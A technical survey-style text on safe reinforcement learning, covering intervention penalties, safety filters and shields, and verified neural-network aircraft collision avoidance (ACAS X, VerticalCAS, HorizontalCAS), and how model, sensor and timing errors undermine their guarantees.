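With the shield on, all four advisors did about equally well. Each figure has a standard error of about 9 wins from chance alone. With the shield off, the advisor trained without one was clearly the best. For a simpler learning agent on another map, though, training behind the shield helped as long as the shield stayed on. That agent won 96 of 100 shielded games, while one trained without the shield won 54.

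Dependence develops for two reasons. The first is that a filter removes the difference between good and bad proposals. At 52 m, proposals of +0.93, +2 and +4 m/s² all result in +0.93 m/s² under the smallest correction, so they receive the same reward and training does not favour the safe one. Switching penalises a proposal of +2 m/s² by braking fully. But at the edge of the safe set, where full braking is the only acceptable command, every proposal has the same result under switching too.

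The second reason is that the advisor never encounters states outside the safe set during training. Once the filter is gone, the advisor's first mistake may take the machine into such states, many of which an unprotected learner would have met. This may be why the Snake player trained without a shield did best when run without one.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that an advisor's dependence on the filter does no harm if the filter is always on. Frequent interventions can still be a nuisance. With the formula-based docking filter, unpenalized advisors triggered an average of 242 interventions per run, while penalized advisors triggered one.

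### How large the charge should be

Penalizing the advisor each time the override intervenes adds cost shaping to a hard override. The override still enforces safety, so a badly chosen penalty can make the advisor slow or clumsy but can't let an unsafe action through.

In theory, the size of the intervention penalty hardly matters. If the filter accepts its own corrections, as it should, then for any advisor that triggers interventions, there is another that proposes the corrected actions directly. The machine behaves the same way and earns the same task reward with either advisor, but the second avoids the penalty. Any positive penalty therefore makes the second advisor better, and no penalty, however large, lowers the best return available. A penalty for failure, by contrast, must exceed some threshold to outweigh the gains from taking risks. With a filter in place, risky actions never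 reach the machine, so there are no such gains to outweigh.

Training rarely finds an exact optimum, though, and a penalty that is too small may be lost among the other rewards. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work, but their docking results give some indication. They set a penalty of 0.001 for each step with an intervention and at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit. With the filter on, the second penalty should never apply. Yet when the evaluation applied both penalties to advisors trained without the intervention penalty, those with the formula-based filter scored about 24 points less than their dockings and progress were worth. They had 242 interventions, so they lost about 0.1 per intervention, and the filtered spacecraft apparently still went slightly over the limit. Returns in the three-dimensional task were low enough to suggest the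 same.

In both of these cases, advisors trained with the penalties did not depend on the filter. In the two-dimensional task with the simulating filter, the only case with no sign of the larger penalty, they stayed dependent. A spacecraft approaching at 0.4 m/s earns 0.005 per step for its progress, five times the smaller penalty of 0.001. The three averages are consistent with 0.001 being too small and 0.1 being large enough, though they don't prove it.

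Too large a penalty for each correction can keep the advisor from learning. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step of driving and nothing for standing still, and the filter corrects a beginner on 30% of driving steps. If the penalty is more than about 3.3 points, the beginner earns more by standing still, and it may never practise enough to find out that skilled driving avoids the penalty.

A large charge also keeps the advisor away from the limit. PPO and SAC add randomness to their actions to explore. If the car's proposals at 52 m scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², a mean of +0.93 m/s² leads to a correction half the time. Reducing this to 1% requires a mean of −0.23 m/s², so the car slows down where it could safely accelerate. The effect was mild in the quadrotor experiments, where the charge cut interventions from 27% to 8% of steps for PPO with continuous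 actions behind a backup controller, but lowered the reward from −0.27 to −0.31.

The Snake advisor's penalty was almost certainly out of proportion to the risk. A win added 100 points and a loss subtracted 100, so a move with a 2% risk of losing reduced the expected score by about 4, but the penalty for it under the strict shield was 100. Könighofer and colleagues also suggest that the advisor has trouble connecting the penalty with the crash, because the penalty falls on a move that might lead to a crash only some moves later.

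Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues avoid a flat charge. In their drone experiments of 2024, the advisor received

r − α · |u_advisor − u|²

where α sets the weight. They tried several forms and found that this one worked best. For the car at 52 m, a proposal of +2 m/s² costs 1.14α, while +1 m/s², just over the limit, costs less than 0.005α. A slight overshoot is therefore almost free, and the advisor can work close to the limit.

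The team combined this penalty with filtering during training and with *safe resets*. Training usually starts each run from a random state, but failure is already unavoidable from some of these states, such as a gap of 30 m at 20 m/s for the car. So before each run, the predictive filter tries to find a safe plan from the proposed starting state, and if it finds none, the computer draws another state. Together, the three changes gave the 20% higher score on the real drone mentioned earlier. The team also reports that the changes reduced chattering and the number of training steps the advisor needed.

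### Where the gradient stops

Recent work has looked more closely at how the learning signal passes through a filter. Most algorithms for continuous actions train two networks. The *critic* estimates an action's return, and the *actor*, here the advisor, shifts its actions in the direction that raises this estimate. If a filter sits between the actor and the machine, the chain rule multiplies the learning signal by the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposed one.

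Under switching, the backup action doesn't depend on the proposal, so during an intervention the derivative is zero and the actor learns nothing from the step. The smallest correction is better, but it loses the part that matters most. For the closed-form barrier filter with its constraint c + b·u + αh ≥ 0, the derivative is

I − b·bᵀ/|b|²

where I is the identity matrix. This matrix removes the component of the signal along b, the direction that leads towards or away from danger, and keeps the rest. The braking car has only one action, so there is no rest and the derivative is again zero.

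Crediting the proposal bypasses the derivative, because the critic then evaluates proposals directly. But *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the problem reappears in the critic. Many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action and the same result, so the critic has no slope to learn there, and any slope it shows may be an estimation error. This is another reason to add a charge. The squared charge has a slope of 2α(u_advisor − u), which is 2.14α at 52 m, and reducing the charge always moves the proposal back towards the actions that the filter accepts.

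*Differentiable filters* let the learning signal pass through the optimisation that computes the correction. This makes the derivative available to the training software but does not change it where it is zero. Cao and colleagues say that many of these filters need computationally demanding optimisation at every step. According to Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the filters also need extra assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of the machine.

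### Building the constraint into the policy

An alternative is to construct the policy so that it can't produce an unsafe action in the first place. Krasowski and colleagues did this for continuous actions by stretching or shrinking the advisor's whole range to fit the safe one. Suppose the car's commands run from −5 to +2 m/s². At 52 m the safe ones run from −5 to +0.93 m/s², so the car executes

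u = −5 + (u_advisor + 5) · 5.93/7

The formula changes an output of +2 to +0.93 m/s² and an output of +1 to +0.08 m/s². Different outputs now produce different commands, and the derivative is 0.85 everywhere instead of dropping to zero at the limit. The formula also changes outputs that were already safe, but the advisor can still reach every safe command.

On the quadrotor, this method gave the best reward of any filter with TD3 (−0.16) but one of the worst with PPO (−0.43). When there are several actions, this version of the method requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range. Real safe sets seldom have that shape, so the largest box that fits may leave out many safe actions.

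AutoSafe, the 2026 method of Cao and colleagues, goes back to blending:

u = (1 − λ) · u_advisor + λ · u_safe

Here λ is the state-dependent weight on the safe action. During training, the derivative of the executed action with respect to the advisor's action is 1 − λ, so the actor receives a signal unless the safe controller has taken over completely. The blend also multiplies the variance of the advisor's random exploration by (1 − λ)², so the machine explores less as it gets closer to danger.

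To choose λ, they start from a *safety margin*, a number that is positive for acceptable actions. Let μ be the margin's average over the advisor's random proposals, σ its standard deviation and m_safe the margin of the safe action. The smallest λ that keeps the probability of an unacceptable command below δ is then

λ = (βσ − μ)/(m_safe − μ + βσ)

limited to values between 0 and 1, where β is 2.33 for δ = 1% if the margins follow a normal distribution.

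For the car, the margin can be the largest acceptable acceleration minus the actual acceleration. If the advisor's proposals at 52 m average +2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5, then μ = −1.07, m_safe = 5.93 and λ = 0.27. The blended commands average +0.09 m/s², and 1% of them exceed the limit. A hard filter would have corrected 98% of the same proposals. If the advisor learns to propose −1 m/s² on average, λ drops to zero and the car follows the advice unchanged. In the full method, λ follows a smooth curve whose steepness the algorithm also learns, so λ can rise earlier and more gradually or later and more sharply.

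Cao and colleagues report that AutoSafe was about as safe as standard filters on a range of simulated tasks and matched or beat other safe learning methods in performance. They also used it to train an advisor on a physical cart-pole.

The formula for λ is not a hard guarantee. A 1% risk at each step adds up over a run, so the method can keep a hard check on the final action. The formula also assumes that the margin changes in a straight line between the advice and the safe action, which is exactly true of the braking car but not of the drone that must clear a pole straight ahead by 1 m. Suppose the advisor's proposals pass 0.9 m to the left on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the safe action passes 1.5 m to the right. If the margin is the clearance beyond 1 m, then μ = −0.1, m_safe = 0.5 and λ is 0.40. On average, the blended command takes the drone almost straight into the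 pole.

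## Aircraft collision avoidance: both methods on one advisor

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system as a last safeguard for when air traffic control and the pilots have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It issues an instruction to climb or descend, usually within the last minute before a possible collision. Researchers have applied both cost shaping and hard override to closely related versions of this system.

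The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), in wide use since the mid-1990s, follows hand-written rules. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), chooses its instructions to the pilot, called *advisories*, by comparing their costs. The advisor, in the sense used so far, is the component that selects the advisories, either a large table or a neural network that imitates the table.

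ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, has passed through the international standards process and uses a table. The neural networks discussed here belong either to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, or to VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two simplified open-source imitations. Faults in these networks and proofs about them therefore don't apply to the certified system.

### The price of an alert

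In aviation, a *near mid-air collision* occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain how ACAS X balances this danger against the nuisance of alerts. A decision process assigns a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. For vertical advisories, the state consists of the relative altitude, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory.

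The designers compute the table backwards from the moment when horizontal separation runs out. For each state and advisory, they add the immediate cost to the average expected cost of the possible next states, assuming the best advisory at every later step. In flight, the system can't measure the state exactly, so it averages the stored costs over the likely states and issues the advisory with the lowest average.

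So ACAS X is an example of cost shaping from the start. Let C be the charge for a near collision and c the charge for an alert. If there is only one chance to alert, alerting is cheaper when

p_silent − p_alert > c/C

where the two terms on the left are the probabilities of a near collision without and with the alert.

An invented example shows the effect of the ratio C/c. Suppose two aircraft are on crossing paths, and their predicted vertical distance when they pass is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2,000 feet. The prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 200 feet, and an alert adds 500 feet to the distance. Without alerts, 5% of these encounters end in a near collision.

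| C/c | Alert if predicted distance is below | Encounters with an alert | Near collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 340 ft | 17% | 0.59% |
| 100 | 560 ft | 28% | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 720 ft | 36% | 0.084% |
| 10,000 | 840 ft | 42% | 0.081% |

Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 removes four-fifths of the remaining risk. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds alerts and changes almost nothing else, because by then nearly all the remaining near collisions happen despite an alert.

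The same rule explains why the policies that Katz and colleagues show give no advisory shortly before an unavoidable collision. An alert would add cost and bring no benefit. A switching monitor would still hand over to its safety controller in that situation.

Pilots who get too many needless alerts stop trusting the system, so the penalties matter greatly. Katz and colleagues report that tuning ACAS X took 15 months of alternating between simulation and adjustment.

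ACAS X can also add *runtime costs* to the stored ones, for instance to discourage descents near the ground. When both aircraft carry the system, one chooses first and may send the other the message "do not climb". The second aircraft then adds a large cost to every climbing advisory. If the stored costs of any two advisories never differ by more than 1, a runtime cost of 2 ensures that the system never chooses a climb over a permitted advisory. When the list of actions is short and the stored costs are bounded, a large enough runtime cost therefore works as a hard override.

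### Squeezing the table into a network

The tables are too large for much of the computer hardware on today's aircraft, so researchers tried neural networks. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS to study the idea in public. Their training method most heavily penalised errors that could change which advisory scored best.

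| System | Advisories | Table | Networks | Same advisory as the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | 9 | 1.22 GB | 103 KB | 94.9% |
| HorizontalCAS | 5 | 40.6 MB | 442 KB | 97.9% |

Part of the vertical saving comes from leaving out the vertical speed of the other aircraft (the intruder), because the proofs assumed that the intruder flies level. These percentages don't distinguish harmless disagreements from dangerous ones, because alerting a second early and turning the aircraft towards the intruder both count as wrong.

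Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for actual collisions in an older set of 45 networks. They tested the system under easy conditions, in which the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the protected aircraft followed every advisory immediately.

Bak and Tran's method rounds the state to a grid before it reaches the network, so a computer can enumerate the possible inputs. It starts from every possible near collision and works backwards one second at a time, keeping only earlier states in which the network would have issued the advisory in question. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are still outside the system's range of about ten nautical miles, the rounded system is unsafe. Bak and Tran then replayed such cases in the original networks without rounding.

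They usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. In one, the intruder was approaching from behind and the protected aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the networks commanded a turn that took the protected aircraft back into that path. A system can reduce collisions on average, which is how engineers usually judge it, and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

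Random testing also found such cases, but only at lower speeds. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near collisions on average. In 150 million encounters, no near collision involved a protected aircraft flying faster than 452 ft/s, whereas the backward search found one at 882 ft/s. Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe when they restricted the protected aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s.

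It is unclear how much of this is due to compression, because Bak and Tran didn't run the original table on the same encounters, and a slow aircraft may be unable to escape a fast one whatever the advice. But one of their cases does point to the network as the cause. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory jumped from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180° to +180°. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

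### Changing the costs and proving the result

To verify their networks, Julian and Kochenderfer divided the state space into small cells and used a verification tool to list every advisory that the network could issue anywhere in each cell. They then used the equations of motion to compute which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this step until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If the set never included a near collision, the system was safe indefinitely. The method overestimates which cells are reachable, so a failed proof doesn't show that a collision is possible.

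Such a proof needs tighter bounds on the aircraft's motion than the cost calculation does, because it must rule out every collision rather than allow a small probability of one. In the VerticalCAS proof, the intruder flew level. The protected aircraft accelerated vertically by at most 3 ft/s² without an advisory, and by exactly 12.2 or 13.4 ft/s² with one, depending on the advisory's strength. The proof still worked when every acceleration could vary by another 5 ft/s², but failed at 6 ft/s². With 5 ft/s² of variation, the smallest possible vertical gap when horizontal separation was lost was 101 feet, one foot more than the limit.

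This assumed that pilots respond immediately. When pilots could take up to three seconds to respond, near collisions became reachable. For example, the intruder may be slightly above and the network may advise a descent while the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. Once the aircraft has climbed past the intruder, the network advises a climb, but the pilot may by then be following the earlier advice to descend.

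Julian and Kochenderfer's remedy was a runtime cost on repeated reversals. In the proof, they modelled it by keeping the previous advisory whenever the network would have reversed a second time. With that change, the three-second delay no longer led to a near collision. The proof therefore applies to a ban on second reversals, and a finite cost would have to be large enough to act as one. The proof also assumes that the intruder never changes altitude. If it did, a second reversal might be the right response.

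HorizontalCAS needed a different repair. Its proof fixed the protected aircraft's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s. The proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet with no variation in turn rates, but failed when they could vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore lowered the penalty for alerting, recomputed the table and retrained the networks. The new networks alerted earlier and more often, and the proof then held with turn rates varying by 0.2° per second. At that rate a full circle takes half an hour, so the proof still covers only intruders that fly almost straight.

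The proof failed when both aircraft had the same speed. It also failed with a 5% error in the measured position, because in many cells the networks could issue both strong left and strong right. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals there too, but they don't report a proof with that change.

Every change to the stored costs requires a new table, new networks and a new proof. Just listing the possible advisories took 5.5 processor-hours for VerticalCAS and 227 for HorizontalCAS. Rounding the inputs greatly reduces the computation. At the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved a rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, though their proof did not allow for stray turning.

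### Safe and safeable advisories

A hard repair starts from the manoeuvre instead of the network. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues call a vertical advisory *safe* if following it for the rest of the encounter is certain to prevent a near collision. They worked out when an advisory meets this condition in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

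Take an aircraft in level flight whose pilot receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 ft/s. The pilot must accelerate upwards by at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s². After t seconds, once it has reached 25 ft/s, the aircraft has gained at least

25t − 25²/(2 · 8) ≈ 25t − 39 feet

If the intruder is flying level at the same altitude, the vertical separation must exceed 100 feet before the horizontal distance shrinks to 500 feet. Reaching that separation takes about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory isn't safe if less time remains.

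A slow pilot makes a large difference. Jeannin and colleagues also consider a pilot who takes up to five seconds to respond and may do anything in the meantime, including accelerating downwards at 0.5 g. By their formulas, the same climb is then safe only if it starts about 45 seconds ahead, but VerticalCAS looks only 40 seconds ahead.

They used these formulas to build a controller that, at each decision, may keep the present advisory or change to any other that passes the test. It may display "clear of conflict", which leaves the pilot free, only if some advisory would still work after both the pilot's delay and the system's own. They proved with a theorem prover that this controller never allows a near collision, however often it changes its advice. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses among the advisories that pass, so a cost table or a network could make that choice.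 The proof assumes that the intruder keeps a constant velocity and that the protected aircraft doesn't turn.

Jeannin and colleagues then used the immediate-response test to check a July 2014 development version of the ACAS X table. The first advisory failed in 44,306 of the 4,461,600 head-on situations they checked, or about 1%. No advisory could have prevented a near collision in 11,524 of these, but a different advisory would have been safe in the other 32,782.

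In one example of what can go wrong, the intruder is 600 feet above the protected aircraft and 20 seconds away, descending at 25 ft/s while the protected aircraft climbs at 33 ft/s. If both continue, the protected aircraft passes about 560 feet above the intruder. The table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at once gains about 68 more feet, while the intruder descends to 100 feet above where the protected aircraft started, so they pass about 30 feet apart.

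The ACAS X developers had found some of these problems themselves and planned to correct them. But not all of the cases are errors, because the table's costs favour waiting and a later advisory may still prevent the collision. A fairer test is whether an advisory is *safeable*, meaning that after it has taken effect for one step, some later advisory can still prevent a near collision.

Suppose the only manoeuvre is a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot responds at once, and the intruder is at the same altitude. If the aircraft stays level for the next second, "clear of conflict" is safeable with 7 seconds left, because the remaining 6 seconds are enough for the climb. It is not safeable with 6 seconds left, because only 5 would remain. Like the half-second braking test for the car, this test permits any command that still leaves a way to escape.

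### A network that cannot choose an unsafeable advisory

In *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020) built this test into a network for VerticalCAS. They report that an earlier study found thousands of states in which ordinary VerticalCAS networks chose an unsafeable advisory.

The network scores every advisory and selects the one with the highest score. It contains predictors that each enforce a different combination of the rules that can apply at once, and 30 combinations were enough. The final scores are a weighted average of the predictors' outputs. As the state approaches the region where an advisory becomes unsafeable, the weight of every predictor that doesn't enforce the rule against that advisory falls, and it is zero inside the region.

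Averaging is risky here too, as it was with the drone and the pole. Suppose advisory A is unsafeable. One predictor scores A, B and C at 2, 3 and 0, and another scores them at 2, 0 and 3. Neither predictor ranks A first, but their equal average is 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so A wins. Mell and colleagues therefore require an unsafeable advisory to have the lowest score in every predictor, so that it also has the lowest score in every average.

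The guarantee holds before, during and after training, whatever the weights. They tested it with two of the nine possible previous advisories:

| Previous advisory | Network | Same advisory as the table | Unsafeable advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | ordinary | 96.87% | 0.22% |
| Clear of conflict | constrained | 96.69% | 0% |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | ordinary | 93.89% | 0.20% |
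| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | constrained | 94.78% | 0% |

The constraint barely reduced accuracy. It increased the network from 270 nodes to 2,880, still far smaller than the table. Mell and colleagues didn't simulate whole encounters. A guarantee for a complete flight would need all nine networks and correct regions, and the encounter would have to start while a safeable advisory still existed.

### Safety nets

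A *safety net* corrects the network's mistakes with a lookup list. To build the list, the designers compare the network with the original table at every grid point and store the table's advisory wherever the two differ. In flight, the system checks the list first and uses the network only if the state isn't on it. This is a hard override because a stored entry takes precedence whatever the network's scores are.

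In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built and open-sourced safety nets for the published versions of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They trained networks to predict only the best advisory, instead of a score for each one. The networks agreed with the table at 99.65% of the grid points for HorizontalCAS and 97.77% for VerticalCAS, and the exceptions covered the remaining points. A lookup takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, well within the one second available to ACAS X.

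The system is guaranteed to issue the table's advisory at every grid point, but not to prevent collisions. If the table's advisory is "do not climb" where climbing would have been safe, the safety net preserves it. Between grid points, the system uses the nearest grid point, whereas the original method interpolates between neighbouring points.

The memory savings are also less clear than they look:

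| System | Networks | Exceptions | Total | One byte per grid point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB | 4.8 MiB | 2.1 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB | 222.8 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table for ACAS X needs, but that table belongs to a much larger system. The last column gives the calculated size of a plain list of the best advisory at each grid point. Such a list would give the same answers as the safety net, without a network and in less space. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter storage would shrink the VerticalCAS version to about 20 MiB, which would be smaller than the plain list. For HorizontalCAS, the networks alone are larger than the list. The size comparison could change for the full ACAS X, whose tables have far more states, but nobody has built a safety net of that size.

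Storing only the best advisory also discards the advisories' scores, which ACAS X uses when there are several intruders. It compares each advisory's scores against every intruder and picks the advisory whose worst score is best. Runtime costs also require the scores, so the safety nets of Christensen and colleagues could not use Julian and Kochenderfer's reversal cost without being redesigned, although they could still simply ban reversals.

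### How the repairs compare

| Repair | Near collisions | Needless alerts | Reversals | Memory | Proof effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal cost, modelled as a ban (VerticalCAS) | none possible with a 3-second delay and a level intruder | no figure | at most one | 103 KB | 5.5 processor-hours to list advisories |
| Cheaper alerts (HorizontalCAS) | none possible at two fixed speeds in nearly straight flight | more alerts, no figure | no figure | 442 KB before retraining | 227 processor-hours before retraining |
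| No unsafeable advisories (VerticalCAS, in part) | not simulated | no figure | no figure | 2,880 nodes instead of 270 | prove the regions once |
| Safety net (both) | as in the table at grid points | as in the table at grid points | as in the table at grid points | 4.8 and 222.8 MiB | compare every grid point |

The columns don't support a ranking. The 103 KB and the 222.8 MiB both refer to VerticalCAS, but only the safety net accounts for the intruder's vertical speed. The processor-hours exclude the later reachability steps, and the hard repairs have no comparable timings. None of these studies tested a soft and a hard repair on the same encounters.

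The biggest gap in the evidence is how often these systems would alert. Julian and Kochenderfer widened their proof by lowering the penalty for alerts, but they don't say how many more alerts a pilot would hear. The constrained network could avoid unsafeable advisories by alerting earlier or by choosing a different manoeuvre, and its accuracy figures don't distinguish between the two. Engineers normally judge these systems by the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it, together with the rate of alerts in harmless encounters. Researchers could measure both for all four repairs, because the code for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS and statistical models of real encounters are public.

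## What the guarantees depend on

The aircraft proofs held only while pilots responded quickly enough and intruders flew almost straight. Every hard override depends on conditions like these. Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real machine differs significantly from it. The sensor readings, the timing of the commands and the definition of failure also have to be right.

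### Brakes weaker than the model assumes

Suppose the braking car's filter is set for braking at 5 m/s², but the brakes are worn and manage only 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 40 m, but the car needs 400/8 = 50 m. The filter therefore classifies gaps between 40 and 50 m as safe, although a collision is already unavoidable. It lets the car hold its speed at a gap of 50 m, and half a second later the gap is 40 m. The filter then commands full braking, and the car hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s.

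The band of wrongly accepted gaps is v²/8 − v²/10 = v²/40 metres wide. That is 2.5 m at 10 m/s and 22.5 m at 30 m/s, so tests at low speed could easily miss the error.

### Wrong readings

Sensor errors have the same effect. If the speedometer shows 19 m/s when the car is doing 20, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 36.1 m. A car that starts braking there hits the obstacle at 6.2 m/s, even with perfect brakes. A distance reading that is 4 m too long leads to a collision at about the same speed.

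Sensors also have a limited range, whereas standard barrier filters assume that the barrier function h is known everywhere. Smaili and Berkane therefore apply the barrier condition only when h falls below a chosen value. The sensor must still detect the obstacle before h reaches that value. Suppose h is the distance to the obstacle minus the car's stopping distance, and the chosen value is 24 m. A car at 20 m/s with a stopping distance of 40 m then needs a sensor range of 64 m.

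A camera can also miss an obstacle completely. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a machine out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies objects correctly. If the advisor and the filter use the same camera, and it misses a pedestrian in one encounter in 1,000, the filter is no help in that encounter. A separate laser scanner with the same miss rate would reduce joint misses to one in a million encounters, provided the two sensors fail independently. The monitoring design that Hess and colleagues take from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 supplies the same information to the learned controller, the monitor and the backup, so it doesn't provide this independence by itself.

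### Late commands

The half-second test assumes that the next command arrives within half a second. At 20 m/s and a gap of 50 m, the test lets the car hold its speed. If the computer stalls and the next command takes a full second, the gap has shrunk to 30 m by the time the car brakes, and it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) use a theorem prover to verify a condition for a car following another, and that condition includes the longest permitted delay, T. The car may close in on its leader only if it could still avoid a collision after doing so for T seconds. With T = 1 second, the car approaching the obstacle could hold 20 m/s only if the gap were at least 60 m.

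### Failures that nobody listed

The car's failure set contains only collisions with the obstacle ahead, so full braking always passes the check, whatever is behind. Suppose another car follows 10 m behind at 20 m/s, and its driver takes a second to react before braking equally hard. The second car hits the first after 2.5 seconds, at a closing speed of 5 m/s, even though the filter has worked as proved.

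To include the car behind, the model would need that car's distance and speed in the state, along with an assumption about its driver. A filter can't detect that its designers have left something out of the model. Hess and colleagues therefore leave identifying hazards and defining the conditions in which the machine may operate to the rest of the development process.

### Bounds, margins and runtime checks

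The usual defence is to design for the worst case within stated limits. If the filter assumes a braking deceleration of 4 m/s², its proof covers any car that can brake at least that hard. In the fog with 40 m of visibility, this assumption lowers the maximum speed from 17.7 to 16 m/s, even for a car with good brakes that could safely go faster.

Worst-case margins add up quickly. Suppose the brakes may manage only 4 m/s², the distance reading may be 4 m too long, the speed reading may be 1 m/s too low, and a command may take a full second. To hold a measured 20 m/s, the car then needs a measured gap of

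4 + 21 · 1 + 21²/8 ≈ 80 m

instead of 50 m, although all four errors will rarely be at their worst together.

A worst-case assumption is useless for some faults. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensors, which fail rarely but with possibly catastrophic results. It is too optimistic to assume that sensors never fail, but assuming that they always fail would rule out almost everything the machine could do. The researchers recommend a shield that limits the probability of failure instead. Setting that limit to zero can reduce reward, as it did for the delivery drone that flew all the way round a building and earned less than those that flew between the buildings.

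Designers can also check whether the model still fits as the machine runs. Fulton and Platzer compare each observed step with the model's prediction. While the two agree, the advisor may choose only from actions that the theorem prover has verified. After a mismatch it may choose any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe.

The test used simulated cruise control with an added error that moved the cars two units closer together with 5% probability. The table shows outcome counts for 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps.

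| Controller | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified actions, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary Q-learning, accurate model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Verified actions, 5% errors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Ordinary Q-learning, 5% errors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

A few model errors caused only a few crashes. But the restricted controller lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting states, and ordinary Q-learning had hardly learned the task, so neither controller was good enough to use. When the error probability rose to 50%, the restricted controller crashed from 41 starting states. A version that rewarded the advisor for returning to states where the model fits crashed from 34.

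A runtime check can also detect a fault too late. Half a second of full braking should slow the car from 20 to 17.5 m/s. If it slows only to 18 m/s, the check reveals the weak brakes, but a car that started braking with 40 m of room now has 30.5 m left and needs 40.5 m to stop. Gentler braking earlier might not have revealed the problem, because worn brakes may still work normally when applied gently.

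### The same errors under cost shaping

Cost shaping also depends on the model. With a large enough safety penalty, the optimal policy stays within the viability kernel of the model it was trained in. If the simulated brakes decelerate the car at 5 m/s² and the reward favours speed, the policy brakes at 40 m. If the real brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car crashes at 8.9 m/s, just like the filtered car.

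The result may be better if training includes weak brakes. Suppose braking 10 m earlier reduces the reward by one point, a crash reduces it by 1,000, and the policy gets no advance information about brake strength. The best policy brakes earlier only if weak brakes occur in more than one training run in 1,000. So whether the car brakes earlier depends on the penalties and on how often the simulator happened to produce weak brakes.

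A penalty that rises as the car gets closer to the obstacle may keep the car well inside the safe set, whereas a permissive filter would let it go to the edge. This margin can protect the car from errors nobody anticipated. But the finished network doesn't contain a figure for the margin, so engineers can only measure it in the conditions they test. The override assumes at least 4 m/s², but that figure is written down and a mechanic can check it.

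### A faulty or tampered advisor

Malware, a corrupted file or a bad update can turn the advisor into a network its designers never tested. A safety penalty offers no protection if an attacker replaces the network, because the penalty acted only during training. A hard override's guarantee doesn't depend on the advisor, so it holds as long as the override's own software, model and inputs are sound. A compromised advisor can still drive the car to the wrong place or keep it from moving.

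With a fixed advice weight w, the advisor has the same share in every command. Suppose the car is 40 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, and a tampered advisor keeps proposing +2 m/s² while the safety controller brakes at 5 m/s². The blended command brakes at 5 − 7w m/s², so the car hits the obstacle at 7.5 m/s if w = 0.1 and at 16.7 m/s if w = 0.5. A weight that adapts to past errors may not help, because the attacker can make the advisor give good advice until the attack.

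False sensor data can defeat both methods. If an attacker adds 20 m to every distance reading, the filter does not brake fully until the true gap is 20 m, and the car crashes at 14 m/s. In a blend, the safety controller calculates its action from the same false distance. A second, independent sensor helps if the filter always uses the shorter reading, since the attacker then has to falsify both. But a false short reading from either sensor can then stop the car.

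A bad advisor also makes errors in the model more dangerous. With brakes of 4 m/s², the filter is wrong in the band between 40 and 50 m. A sensible advisor that starts slowing at 70 m never enters that band, but a tampered one that accelerates until the filter stops it enters it every time. This is one reason to heed the warning from Hobbs and colleagues that runtime assurance can't replace some confidence in the advisor itself.

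### What has to be certified

Safety standards require developers to show that they have reduced risk to an acceptable level. Hess and colleagues write the risk as a product of four factors:

- how often the machine behaves dangerously
- the probability that this leads to a critical event
- the probability that the machine can't bring the event under control
- the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm

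An override mainly reduces the third factor. Suppose an advisor behaves dangerously once every 1,000 hours, a tenth of these cases become critical, and half of all uncontrolled events cause severe harm. To meet the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the override can fail in at most one of every 50,000 critical events. If the advisor behaved dangerously only once every 100,000 hours, one failure in every 500 critical events would be acceptable.

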